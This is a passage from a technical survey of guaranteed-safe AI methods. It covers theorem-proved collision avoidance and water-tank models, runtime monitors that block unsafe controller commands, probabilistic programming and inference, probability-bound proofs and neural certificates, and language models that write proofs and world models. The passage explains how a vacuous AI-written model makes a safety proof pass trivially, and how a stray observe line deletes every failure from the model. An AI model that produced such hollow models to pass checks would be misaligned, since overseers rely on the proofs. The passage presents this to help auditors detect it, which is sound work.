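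Kheterpal and colleagues, who include the study's lead author, estimate the human effort at hundreds of hours, most of it spent simplifying arithmetic in formulas with up to 18 variables. Their program derives the list of cases from the flight path in under a second, but it doesn't produce a proof that KeYmaera X can check. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shortens another part of the work. It uses a proved relation between the two models to transfer the safety theorem from the first formula to the second, so nobody has to prove the second model safe from scratch.

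The study did not prove that ACAS X is safe. Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test, because they did not check the values that the system interpolates between the table's entries. They also assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped the last assumption by using hybrid games, in which two players make their choices independently. They proved that from suitable starting positions the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids the intruder, as long as the intruder's acceleration stays within a limit. The result does not guarantee that the table will recommend that manoeuvre.

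### Checking a controller while it runs

KeYmaera X can also use a method called ModelPlex to generate a monitor that compares a controller with the proved model during operation. The monitor sits between the controller and the machinery, where it can block a command and switch to a safe fallback. For the tank, a looser model could allow the controller to do anything except switch the pump on at 96 litres or more. The level would then stay below 100 litres if the pump works, by the same two cases as before. A neural network could make the decisions without being analysed, because the monitor would block the only dangerous command.

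A second monitor compares the sensor readings with the model, in which the water level can't rise after an "off" command. If the pump fails to turn off, it adds water faster than people can draw it, so the level always rises and the monitor detects the failure. By then the real tank no longer behaves as modelled, so the proof no longer applies. The fallback, perhaps a second valve, needs its own model and proof.

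### Chance and ignorance

The basic logic handles the unknown demand well, since the proof covers every draw from 0 to 3 litres. It has no way to state that a pump failure has probability 0.001. A modeller can leave the failure open as a choice and count how often it happens, with n starting at 0:

```
?x >= 88; { p := 0;  ++  p := 4; n := n + 1; }
```

The invariant is now x < 92 + 4n. A failure raises the level by at most 4 litres and the limit by exactly 4, and the other cases work as before. With this invariant, the prover can check the earlier hand argument that an overflow needs at least three failures. Turning that count into a probability still happens outside the logic, and is simple only because the failures are independent and counting them is enough.

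Platzer's 2011 stochastic extension adds random assignments, choices with fixed weights and differential equations with noise. Its rules can bound the probability that a quantity ever exceeds a limit. However, weighted choices replace nondeterministic ones, so the modeller would have to invent probabilities for the demand. Neither version can express the intermediate case, Knightian uncertainty, in which the failure rate is known only to lie between, say, 0.0005 and 0.0015.

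### Proofs and models written by AI

AI systems have begun to reduce the human effort in these proofs. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, connected GPT-5, a 2025 model, to KeYmaera X. GPT-5 proposes a proof script, the prover runs it, and GPT-5 summarises what went wrong before trying again. The combined system proved all five of the hard problems the team chose, none of which the prover's own automation could solve. It proved only two when GPT-5 received the full list of failed attempts instead of a summary. A human expert had needed three days to prove one of the five, which concerned the coolant in a nuclear power plant. The first batch of four parallel attempts took 47 minutes and cost $6.90.

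In another problem, a forest department has to keep predators and prey above minimum numbers, but it can add animals only at unpredictable times. In GPT-5's proof, the department brings both populations to the point where births and deaths balance, so the numbers stay constant however long the next wait lasts. GPT-5 proved this with a rule for differential equations that people rarely use. Its 49-line script also contains some steps that look pointless but work around a bug in KeYmaera X. The bug had blocked a legitimate step, and a small core is meant to ensure that failures are harmless in this way.

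The team also had the system design controllers for the same five problems and prove them correct. It succeeded on four, with a budget of $10 per problem.

Writing the model is a separate task, which *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (2025) studies for problems about motion. The prover gives much less protection against mistakes in this task. Suppose an AI system writes the tank's demand as `?(d < 0 & d > 3)`. No number passes this test, so the program discards every run that enters the loop. Only the run with zero repetitions remains, and the proof that the level stays below 92 litres becomes trivial. The prover accepts this model because a hybrid program may have no runs at all, as *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) notes. An auditor can catch this mistake by also requiring a proof of ⟨α⟩(t = 1), where α is one pass through the loop, because that formula is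 true only if a pass can last a full minute. But if the AI system had wrongly limited the demand to between 1 and 3 litres, the model would pass this check, and only someone who knew how people use the taps would notice the error.

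## Probabilistic programming languages as world models

A probabilistic program is ordinary code with two extra instructions, one that draws a random value and one that conditions on an observation. *Handling JAX* (2026) uses their usual names, `sample` and `observe`. Probabilistic programming languages also come with inference algorithms, which work out the probabilities of unknown quantities from the observed ones. A typical probabilistic program gives every choice a probability, whereas the basic hybrid programs of KeYmaera X leave choices open without assigning probabilities.

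### Sampling and conditioning

With whole-litre draws, the tank looks like this in a simplified notation:

```
level = 90
overflow = false
repeat 60 times:
    draw = sample(uniform(0, 1, 2, 3))
    if level < 88:
        pump = 4
    else if sample(bernoulli(0.001)):   // the "off" command fails
        pump = 4
    else:
        pump = 0
    level = level + pump - draw
    if level > 100: overflow = true
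return overflow
```

Here `bernoulli(p)` is true with probability p. One run returns true or false, and the program's semantics is the probability of each answer. The controller and the pump are the same as in the PRISM model, but the fourth line differs because the modeller has had to invent a distribution for demand.

Conditioning lets the program learn from records. Suppose that on 10% of nights the household is away and draws nothing, and that the first three readings after the start all show 90 litres. The modeller adds one line before the loop and changes two things inside it:

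```
away = sample(bernoulli(0.1))                         // before the loop
draw = 0 if away else sample(uniform(0, 1, 2, 3))     // replaces the old draw
observe(level == 90)                                  // in the first three minutes
```

Like the test ?Q in a hybrid program, the `observe` instruction discards every run in which the condition is false. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining runs so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, p(z | x) = p(x, z) / p(x), where x is what the modeller observed and z is everything unknown.

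The level stays at 90 after an "off" command only if the pump obeys and nobody draws water. This has probability 0.999 in an empty house and a quarter of that in an occupied one, so each unchanged reading multiplies the odds of an empty house by four. The odds start at 1 to 9 and become 4 to 9, 16 to 9 and 64 to 9, so the probability that the house is empty rises from 10% to 31%, 64% and 88%. The predicted probability of an overflow was 3.3 in a million before any readings. After three unchanged readings, it is about 2.5 in 100,000 for the remaining 57.

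A real gauge has some error, and a continuous level has zero probability of equalling any exact number. So in the core language of *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (2024), `observe` takes a distribution and a recorded value. It weights each run by how likely the recorded value is under that run's distribution, so runs that fit the record poorly get little weight and no run has to match it exactly.

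If no run fits the observations, the result is undefined. This is safer than the hybrid program with impossible demand, where the same mistake made the proof trivial. But a modeller who writes `observe(level <= 100)` inside the loop, perhaps as a sanity check, deletes every overflow from the model and gets an overflow probability of zero. An auditor should check that each `observe` corresponds to an actual measurement.

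### Church, Stan, Gen and Dice

The main languages differ in what a program may contain and in who designs the inference algorithm.

*Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012) puts very few limits on the program. The language is based on a subset of Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and its programs can call themselves and create new functions as they run. Evaluating an expression draws a sample from its distribution, and a procedure called `query` draws a sample that satisfies a condition. Church can also memoise a random function, so that repeated calls with the same arguments return the first result instead of sampling again. A modeller could use this for a town with any number of houses. The first call to `(away 'house-17)` flips a coin, and every later call returns the same answer.

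Stan is much narrower and is a common choice for statistics. A Stan program defines the logarithm of a probability density over continuous parameters (Carpenter, Gelman and colleagues, 2017, *Stan*). Stan's sampler follows the slope of this function, so it needs parameters that can change smoothly. Pump faults are discrete, since a command either fails or doesn't. According to Stan's *Latent Discrete Parameters*, the modeller has to add up the discrete cases by hand. This is easy for one recorded minute of the tank, which has only two cases. For a 60-minute forecast, adding them up efficiently means writing out roughly the calculation that PRISM automates.

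Gen separates the model from the inference algorithm, and its users can write both. In *Gen* (2018), Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues fitted a line to data with outliers, using one model and three inference programs that differed in speed and accuracy. They also list models that Gen can represent and Stan can't, including those with an unknown number of objects. *Inferring Signaling Pathways with Probabilistic Programming* (2020) uses Gen for its expressive power, but notes that the user has to supply a customised inference procedure.

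Dice computes exact answers but doesn't support continuous variables or recursion. *Scaling Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (Holtzen, Van den Broeck and Millstein, 2020) introduced it for programs made of coin flips, conditions, bounded loops and simple functions. The tank with whole-litre draws fits these limits.

### Short, causal, readable models

Dalrymple and colleagues call probabilistic programs a promising form for world models because they are expressive and interpretable. One program can combine probabilities, ordinary code and learned parts such as neural networks. They cite some practical success with driving scenarios and suggest that language models could write such programs.

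The programs are short because they describe the process that generates outcomes instead of listing each outcome. The tank program would still have one line for the amount people draw if there were a hundred possible amounts, while the PRISM model above has a separate line for each amount and pump setting.

A program can also record causes. In Church's main example of causal reasoning, rain or a sprinkler makes grass wet, and `query` computes the probability of rain given wet grass. The tank program's inference from levels to an empty house also ran from effect to cause. To predict the effect of an intervention, the modeller replaces a line instead of adding an observation, and the two give different answers. For example, a modeller who observes the pump running at 90 litres can conclude that an "off" command failed, while replacing the pump's lines with `pump = 4` shows what a stuck pump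 would do but gives no information about faults.

Counterfactuals are also easier to test. The doubled PRISM model had to run two tanks side by side to find out whether an overflow would have happened anyway. In Gen, a trace records every random choice of a run under its own name, so a modeller can take a run that overflowed, keep its draws and faults, and rerun it with a controller that always commands "off". This still assumes that the faults would have been the same, but now does so explicitly.

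A probabilistic program can fit the data perfectly and still get interventions wrong. For example, a program could sample the final water level first and then a demand that fits it, and give every record exactly the same probability as a program that samples demand first. It would answer `observe` queries correctly but intervention queries wrongly, because it treats the level as the cause of the demand. No amount of passive data can distinguish the two programs, but a person who knows that demand changes the water level can tell them apart by reading the code, which is the best argument for readable models.

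### How far to trust the numbers

Inference algorithms fall roughly into exact, Monte Carlo and variational methods, and the guarantees they give are very different.

Exact inference adds up the probabilities of all runs. The tank has up to eight combinations of draw and fault each minute, so there could be 8⁶⁰, or about 10⁵⁴, runs of 60 minutes. Dice avoids listing them by translating a program into a decision diagram, the compact form that Storm can also use. The tank's future depends only on its current level, so all histories that reach 91 litres at the same minute can share one calculation. That leaves roughly 20 levels to consider at each of 60 readings. Dice also translates each function once and reuses the result at every call. Holtzen and colleagues proved the translation correct and handled programs with hundreds of thousands of random variables. They also showed that the problem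 is PSPACE-hard in general, so the method depends on programs having such structure.

Monte Carlo methods estimate probabilities from samples. In plain simulation, one runs the program many times and counts the overflows. Suppose nobody ever draws water, so the true probability p is 3.3 in 100,000. To get within 10% of it with 95% confidence, the number of runs has to be about

(1.96 / 0.1)² / p ≈ 12 million.

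A laptop can run that many simulations of a tank. The number of runs needed becomes an obstacle when each one simulates a power grid, or when the limit is one in a billion. Showing only that the probability is below 1 in 10,000 takes fewer runs, usually about 200,000. Either way, the statement has a 5% chance of being wrong, which more runs can reduce but never eliminate.

A better sampling scheme needs far fewer runs. If the program makes "off" commands fail 5% of the time and weights each run to correct for this, about 1,200 runs give the same precision as twelve million. Gen lets users write such schemes. But choosing 5% took some knowledge of how the tank overflows, and a badly chosen scheme can miss the dangerous runs without any sign that it has.

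Conditioning makes plain simulation wasteful, because most runs contradict the records. Markov chain Monte Carlo instead starts from one run that fits and keeps changing it. Zaiser, Czenszak and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs*, describe how a system scores a run: it executes the program again, looks up each recorded choice instead of drawing a new one, and multiplies the probabilities of those choices. If the old score is w and the new one w′, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm accepts a proposed change with probability

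min(1, h · w′ / w),

where h corrects for proposals that are likelier in one direction than in the other. In the tank, adding one fault divides the score by 999. The algorithm therefore rejects nearly all such changes, and it will rarely visit a run with three faults.

Given unlimited time, the share of visits to each kind of run converges to its true probability, but after a finite time there is usually no proven bound on the error. *Flexible and efficient Bayesian pharmacometrics modeling using Stan and Torsten, Part I* (Margossian, Zhang and Gillespie, 2022) reports that Stan has numerous diagnostics that let modellers check whether inference is reliable. Passing these checks does not prove that the inference is reliable. Dalrymple and colleagues put methods that converge only in the limit at level 6 of their verifier scale, and sound bounds at level 9. The software can also be wrong.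 Zaiser and colleagues found that Gen's shortcuts for recomputing scores contained bugs that could make inference fail silently. Their alternative turns the program into deterministic code that computes the score, then speeds up that code, with a separate correctness proof for each step.

Variational inference approximates the true distribution with the closest member of a simpler family, and RDocumentation's *R Interface to Stan* calls the result "rough". One such family treats the draws in different minutes as independent, so none of its members can express "either no draws at all or random ones". After one unchanged reading, the house is empty with probability 31%, and the true probability of a later overflow is about 1 in 100,000. The usual measure of distance is the average of ln(q/p) under the approximation q, where p is the true distribution. This distance is −ln(9/13) ≈ 0.37 for random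 draws and −ln(4/13) ≈ 1.18 for permanent zeros, so the method chooses random draws and leaves out the possibility that the house is empty. It then puts the probability of overflow at about 3 in a billion, which is thousands of times too low. Including `away` in the family would prevent this particular error, but the method supplies no error bound that would reveal it.

### What an invented demand does to the result

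Even exact inference gives a result that depends on the probabilities the program assumes. The first tank program treats all four draws as equally likely, which makes the exact probability of overflow about 2.7 in a billion. The true worst case is 3.3 in 100,000, about 12,000 times higher. The program's figure is lower because people in its model usually draw enough water between faults for the level to sink back. Both figures satisfy the tank's specification, but if the limit were one in a million, the program would meet the specification and the real tank could violate it.

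A more careful distribution doesn't solve the problem. With a 10% chance of an empty house, the figure is 3.3 in a million, but the 10% is made up. Whatever distribution the modeller picks, the result is an average over patterns of demand, and an average can't exceed the largest value. Any error in the model's estimate of the upper probability that the specification requires will therefore be an underestimate.

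One could instead make the demand an input of the program and run inference separately for each pattern. There are 4⁶⁰, or about 10³⁶, fixed patterns of whole-litre draws, so this works only if an argument shows in advance which pattern is worst or a proof covers all of them at once. A language can also let programs leave some probabilities unspecified. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) takes this approach, using Dice's method of translation.

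### Random functions and quasi-Borel spaces

In the tank program every draw is a number or a truth value. A modeller may prefer to draw a whole function, such as a demand curve for the night:

```
base   = sample(uniform between 1 and 2)
slope  = sample(uniform between -0.01 and 0.01)
demand = function(t): base + slope * t
```

The rest of the model can then call `demand(t)` without referring to how the curve was generated. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar program that draws a random straight line and conditions it on five noisy points. Fitting polynomials instead requires changing only the code that draws the function.

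Ordinary probability theory has no general account of such programs. On a continuous space it assigns probabilities only to certain sets, called measurable. A function is measurable if, for every measurable set of outputs, the inputs that lead there also form a measurable set. Without this property, the output for a random input may have no well-defined distribution. To treat functions from the real numbers ℝ to ℝ as random values, one needs a choice of measurable sets of functions that makes the most basic operation measurable, namely applying a function to an argument:

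eval(f, t) = f(t)

Aumann proved that no such choice exists. One could describe this program in terms of `base` and `slope`, without a distribution over functions, but that requires rewriting the whole program, and the meaning of the whole no longer comes from the meanings of its parts. Church avoids part of the difficulty by rounding real numbers to finite precision, so that each basic type has only countably many values.

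Heunen and colleagues repair the theory by starting from random values instead of measurable sets. Imagine that all randomness comes from a single real number r. A random value in a set X is then a function α that gives an outcome α(r) in X for each r. A quasi-Borel space is a set X together with a collection of such functions, which count as its random values. The collection has to follow three rules:

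- It contains every constant function, so a fixed value counts as random.
- If it contains α, it also contains α(f(r)) for every measurable f from ℝ to ℝ.
- If one cuts ℝ into countably many measurable pieces and uses a different member of the collection on each, the result is also a member.

A probability distribution on X is a pair (α, μ), where α maps ℝ to X and μ is an ordinary distribution on ℝ. Sampling from the pair means drawing r from μ and returning α(r). A function from X to Y is admissible if it turns random values of X into random values of Y.

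When α takes values in the functions from X to Y, each α(r) is a function. In this theory, α is a random function if the two-input function (r, x) ↦ α(r)(x) is admissible. A random function is thus an ordinary function with one extra, random input. For the demand curve, this two-input function is (r, t) ↦ base(r) + slope(r) · t.

Application now works. Let α be a random function and β a random argument. The result is

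r ↦ α(r)(β(r)),

which one gets by putting the random pair (r, β(r)) into the admissible two-input function, so it is a random value of Y. Aumann's theorem still holds. It assumes the standard way of building measurable sets of pairs, and quasi-Borel spaces allow more of them.

*Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) notes that the two theories agree on numbers, finite lists of numbers and the other well-behaved spaces of everyday probability. The repair therefore doesn't change the tank's figures, and it doesn't speed up inference. It is useful for guaranteed-safe AI because it lets modellers pass functions around freely, and so build large models from parts, while each part keeps an exact meaning. A later generalisation, *Quasi-Measurable Spaces* (2021), drops the third rule and allows other sources of randomness. It also notes that both kinds of space support a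 logic with "for every" and "there exists", which specifications need.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is funding a project to turn quasi-Borel spaces into a calculus for stochastic processes. Ohad Kammar of the University of Edinburgh, one of the inventors of quasi-Borel spaces, leads it with Justus Matthiesen and Jesse Sigal. The syntax is meant to suit automatic type checking and version control. The team also plans to embed other formalisms, such as imprecise probability, in the calculus, or the calculus in them. The tank example needs the connection to imprecise probability because a quasi-Borel semantics alone still assigns the program a single distribution for demand.

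## Proving probability bounds for probabilistic programs

Inference computes or estimates the probability of an event in a probabilistic program. A proof of a bound shows that this probability is at most some number, though that number may be far above the true probability. A single proof can cover every pattern of demand and every starting level.

A rough bound for the tank can be proved in a few lines. The 60 commands produce at most 0.06 failures on average, and an overflow needs at least three. If three or more failures had a probability above 2%, they alone would bring the average above 0.06. So the probability of an overflow is at most 2%, whatever people draw. But the specification allows only 1 in 10,000, so this bound is 200 times too high.

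### Working backwards through a program

A common way to prove facts about a program is to start with the condition wanted at the end and work backwards, finding what must be true before each instruction. For the level to be at most 100 litres after `level := level + 4`, it must be at most 96 before. The expectation calculus works backwards in the same way, but with expected values instead of true-or-false conditions. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (2023) credits Kozen with pioneering it in the 1980s, and McIver and Morgan with extending it to open choices in 2005. Kaminski and colleagues later developed other versions, including one for a program's expected running time.

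The calculation starts with a function f of the final state. To find the probability of an event, one uses the function that is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, written [event]. Each rule turns the expected value after an instruction into the expected value before it:

| Instruction | Expected value of f before it |
|---|---|
| x := e | f with e in place of x |
| C₁; C₂ | Apply the rule for C₂ to f, then the rule for C₁ to the result |
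| {C₁} [p] {C₂} | p times the value for C₁ plus (1 − p) times the value for C₂ |
| Open choice | The largest value over the options, for an upper bound |
| while G {C} | The smallest function W that equals f where G is false, and the value of W before C where G is true |

At 88 litres or more, one minute of the tank is a three-line program:

```
draw := any number from 0 to 3
{ pump := 4 } [0.001] { pump := 0 }
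level := level + pump - draw
```

The event is an overflow, so f is [level > 100]. Working backwards gives:

- Before line 3: [level + pump − draw > 100]
- Before line 2: 0.001 · [level + 4 − draw > 100] + 0.999 · [level − draw > 100]
- Before line 1: 0.001 · [level > 96] + 0.999 · [level > 100]

The last step sets the draw to zero because that maximizes the value. From 98 litres, for example, the upper probability of an overflow within the minute is 0.001. The formula also covers fractional levels, which the PRISM model leaves out.

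The way to handle an open choice depends on what is being proved. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) takes the maximum, which is required for a limit on harm. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (2026) takes the minimum, which suits a guarantee that something good happens. For the tank, taking the minimum would mean assuming that people draw 3 litres, and the risk from 98 litres would wrongly appear to be zero.

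The loop rule takes the smallest function so that runs that never leave the loop count as zero. If the modeller puts the tank's full minute in a loop that counts down from 60, the rule gives the equations that PRISM's checker solves one reading at a time. A loop with no limit on its length may have no last round to start from, but an upper bound needs only an invariant. Here, that is a function I that is at least f where the loop stops and at least its own expected value after one more pass where the loop continues.

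Suppose a program tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, adding 1 to c for each head, and the claim is that c rises by at most 1 on average. The invariant should be c + 1 while the tossing continues and c once it has stopped. After one more toss, the invariant is c + 2 for heads and c for tails, so its average is c + 1, the same as before the toss. Using c + 1 in both cases fails because it allows for another increase after tails, when c can no longer change. The values after a toss would then be c + 2 and c + 1, and their average, c + 1.5, is higher than the value before the toss.

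Lower bounds need extra conditions, because reversing the inequalities does not give a valid rule. For a loop that runs forever, the constant 1 would satisfy the reversed inequalities, wrongly implying that the program reaches its goal with probability 1.

### The Caesar verifier

The tool Caesar automates this calculus. *Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) reports on five years of the tool's development. The user writes a program in Caesar's language, HeyVL, states the bound to be proved and supplies a proof rule for each loop, such as an invariant. Caesar works backwards through the code and reduces the claim to inequalities, which the solver Z3 checks.

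Their main example is a protocol that sends packets over a noisy channel. Each attempt fails with probability 0.01, and the sender gives up after a fixed number of failed attempts at one packet. The claim is that the probability of giving up is at most

1 − (1 − 0.01^maxTries)^packets

With three attempts per packet and 1,000 packets, this is about 1 in 1,000. The proof covers all values of the two parameters at once.

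Researchers have also used Caesar to prove exact success probabilities for Rabin's mutual exclusion protocol, which uses random draws to decide which process may use a shared resource. Another proof shows that Ben-Or's protocol, which computers use to agree on a value, finishes with probability 1 under a fairness condition on the order in which they act. These are small programs with subtle behaviour. The benchmarks in *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs* (2023), which introduced Caesar, had 19 to 270 lines and took 0.2 seconds to verify on average and 2.3 at most.

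Caesar also warns users when a proof rule can't support the claim. For example, cutting a loop off after ten passes can only underestimate the probability of an event. If the result exceeds the claimed limit, the claim is false, but a result below the limit doesn't prove the claim.

Those times exclude the work of finding the invariant, which the user normally has to supply. Schröer and colleagues plan to have language models suggest invariants. Checking them means trusting Caesar, which had about 10,000 lines of code in 2023, more than KeYmaera X's small core. HeyVL has built-in sampling only for discrete distributions. Users can handle continuous ones by bounding them with finite sums, but Schröer and colleagues expect this to be an obstacle in machine learning.

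### A certificate for the tank

The same idea works for systems that nobody has written as a program. A supermartingale certificate generalises the first section's table of overflow limits. It is a function V of the system's state with three properties:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every state where harm has occurred.
- From any other state, the expected value of V after one step is at most its present value, however the open choices turn out.

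The value of V at the start is then an upper bound on the probability of harm. If each run is stopped when harm first occurs, or at its end if harm never occurs, the expected value of V at that point is at most its starting value. This expected value is also at least the probability of harm, because V is at least 1 when harm occurs and is never negative. The name comes from probability theory, where a supermartingale is a random quantity that never rises on average, like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching £100 in such a game.

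For the tank, let k be the number of further failures that an overflow needs. It is three at levels up to 92 litres, two above 92 and up to 96, one above 96 and up to 100, and zero after an overflow. With n readings left, let V be B(k, n), the probability of at least k failures in n "off" commands. This is never negative, and it is 1 after an overflow because k is then zero. For k of at least 1, splitting on whether the next command fails gives

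B(k, n) = 0.999 · B(k, n − 1) + 0.001 · B(k − 1, n − 1)

The remaining property needs a check for each case of the controller's rule:

- **Pump on.** The level is below 88 litres, so it is below 92 at the next reading. Three failures are still needed, with one reading fewer in which they can happen. V goes from B(3, n) to B(3, n − 1), which is no larger.
- **Pump off.** If the pump obeys, the level doesn't rise, so k doesn't fall and V becomes at most B(k, n − 1). If the pump fails, the level rises by at most 4 litres, so k falls by at most one and V becomes at most B(k − 1, n − 1). Weighting these by 0.999 and 0.001 gives at most B(k, n), by the equation above.

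At 90 litres with 60 readings left, V is B(3, 60), or about 3.3 in 100,000. This equals the worst-case figure from the PRISM model, so the certificate gives the best possible bound.

The proof still holds if the pump's failure probability is uncertain or changes from minute to minute, as long as it never exceeds the number used in B, because a lower probability puts less weight on the larger of the two values. With 0.00145 in place of 0.001, the starting value is about 9.8 in 100,000, which still meets the specification. The engineers therefore need to show only that the failure probability never exceeds 0.00145, whatever has happened before. A relay that sticks after one failure would violate this condition.

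The certificate has to depend on the number of readings left, because without a time limit the worst-case probability of overflow is 1, and a function of the level alone could not give a useful bound. Alternatively, one can relax the third property to let V rise by up to β per step on average, which adds 60β to the bound. For the tank, the best such function is V = (3 − k)/3 with β = 1/3000. It starts at zero, so the bound is 60/3000, the same rough 2% as before.

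*Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) reports a similar gap in systems with continuous states. It uses polynomial certificates to prove a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target without entering a danger zone. For a three-dimensional aircraft model over 20 steps, a polynomial of degree 4 that ignored time proved nothing, while a time-dependent one of the same degree proved a bound of 40.6%. With degree 20, the bound rose to 95.6%, and the computation took 685 seconds. The computer proves each inequality by writing the difference between its two sides in terms of sums of squares, which cannot be negative.

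An earlier method solved for the polynomials for all time steps together. On the aircraft model, it ran out of its machine's 128 gigabytes of memory at degree 10. Mazouz and colleagues find the polynomials one at a time, working backward from the end. In the worst case, computing time then grows linearly with the number of steps instead of cubically. Their method must choose each polynomial before computing the remaining ones, so it uses sampled states to estimate where a good bound will matter most. The bound is valid even if the sample is poor, though it may be weaker.

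### Training a neural network as the certificate

Systems with neural controllers rarely have polynomial dynamics, and their certificates are hard to write by hand. The alternative is to train a second neural network as the certificate and then check it. Ammann expects such neural certificates to be far easier to check than to find.

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner et al., 2022) introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale, a function of the system's state that can certify that the system reaches its target safely with probability at least p. The function must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) in unsafe states. Until the system reaches the target or the function reaches that upper value, the function must also fall on average by at least some fixed amount per step, which ensures that one of the two eventually happens.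 The ratio between the two bounds limits the risk of failure to 1 − p.

Training penalises the network for breaking a condition at sampled states, and estimates expected values from samples. The checker can't rely on samples, so it divides the state space into a grid and computes a guaranteed upper bound on the expected value at each grid point. It also computes a bound on how steeply the functions can change. If a condition holds at a grid point by a large enough margin, it must also hold at all nearby states. Any violations are added to the training set, and the cycle repeats.

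Žikelić and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 128 units to certify probabilities of 90% to 93% on three small control tasks. The method can also train the controller alongside the certificate. Starting from poorly trained controllers, they found no valid certificate for any of the tasks when they kept the controllers fixed, but succeeded on two of the three when they trained both networks together.

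Certifying a probability of 90% leaves a risk a thousand times larger than the tank's specification allows. Higher probabilities are harder to certify because the certificate has to rise to 1/(1 − p), which is a million for 99.9999%, and a function that steep needs a very fine grid. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) trained the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate, which has to rise only to about 14. They also computed tighter limits on the networks' steepness. With three hidden layers of 128 units, they certified 99.9999% on four two-dimensional tasks in 42 to 175 seconds on average. One three-dimensional task took about eight minutes. On a four-dimensional task, they certified up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten attempts.

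These certificates apply only at discrete time steps. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024) extended the approach to continuous time in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, which ARIA partly funded. They certified two systems, each two-dimensional, using networks with hidden layers of 32 units. Each check took 15 to 21 seconds on a laptop, and training needed about 3 checks for one system and 11 for the other. The required probabilities were modest, at 90% for reaching the target safely and 90% for staying there.

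Later work covers a wider range of specifications. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) uses polynomials to give upper and lower bounds on the probability of properties written in linear temporal logic. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) also allows any probability threshold, but notes that its certificates, like most others, are incomplete. A true property may have no certificate of the required form, so failing to find one does not show that a system is unsafe.

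*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting the certificate from ordinary reinforcement learning. Many reinforcement learning methods already estimate a value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state. Abate and colleagues proved that, with a suitable reward and some further conditions, subtracting this function from a constant gives a valid certificate. Their theorem covers continuous states, but they tested it on a finite grid world, where they could solve for the value function exactly instead of training a network. The theorem also covers only properties that hold with probability 1, which excludes the tank's specification.

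System size remains the main obstacle. For one two-dimensional system, Neustroev and colleagues began with 400 intervals in each dimension, or 160,000 cells. The same grid in four dimensions would have about 26 billion. Checking a neural certificate therefore takes much more computation than Ammann's description suggests. In a typical run by Badings and colleagues, the checker ran 3 to 10 times at about 20 seconds each, which accounts for much of the total time. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) used even smaller certificate networks than those above, with hidden layers of only four or eight units.

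The methods of Žikelić and of Badings would need changes to handle the tank, even though it has few dimensions. They assume that the controller's output changes gradually with the state, but the tank's controller switches abruptly at 88 litres. They also set no time limit, so the number of readings left would have to become part of the state. Finally, they treat every disturbance as random with a known distribution, so the checker would also have to test the average-decrease condition for every possible draw.

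## World models written as programs by language models

The proofs in the previous section assume that someone has already written a world model. People can write one by hand for a water tank, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that they can for an economy or an ecosystem. They propose, among other approaches, that a language model write the world model as a probabilistic program, which people then inspect. They expect this to scale because AI systems do most of the modeling. They also suggest that the programs may be "interpretable by default" if the language model was trained on human-written code. They see predictive accuracy as a main challenge.

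Generated code has advantages over asking the language model directly what will happen next. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for AI agents, points out that the code runs deterministically, so anyone can reproduce its predictions exactly. A verifier can also analyse it.

### From sentences to programs

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) is an early statement of the idea, and uses a language model to translate English into Church. An observation becomes a condition, a question becomes a query, and an explanation of a new concept becomes a definition that extends the world model. For the tank, "nobody was at home last night" would be a condition, and "a stuck relay keeps the pump running for three minutes" would be a definition.

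The examples were small, and one shows a typical mistake. The language model Codex was given a program about family trees that didn't define "uncle". It proposed a definition that counted any sibling of a parent, including aunts, and left out uncles by marriage. A reader can see both errors in the definition and correct them with a sentence of explanation.

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a whole program for each new situation. Given a story about a sports tournament, the system translates the observations and questions into code, adds background knowledge in English, lists which variables depend on which, and writes the program. A language model scores the candidates at the earlier stages, but the system accepts any final program that runs and returns an answer. The system's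 answers matched people's judgements about as closely as people's judgements matched each other, and more closely than the same language model's direct answers did. But the people were guessing too, so this doesn't show that the programs predict real tournaments, and a world model for guaranteed-safe AI has to fit observations of the world.

### Fitting programs to observations

Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, describe a system that fits programs to recordings of four simulated control tasks. In one task, a robot arm with two links has to move its fingertip to a target. The system can't see the simulator's code. It turns each recorded frame into a list of objects and positions, and then proceeds as follows:

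1. The prompt gives a language model the variables and their ranges, the objects in the scene, and 16 recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It asks for six short programs that predict the next state. They must differ in structure, such as whether objects have momentum, and not only in their numbers. Each may have up to 12 named constants.
2. The system runs each program on 32 transitions. If a program fails, the language model gets one chance to repair it.
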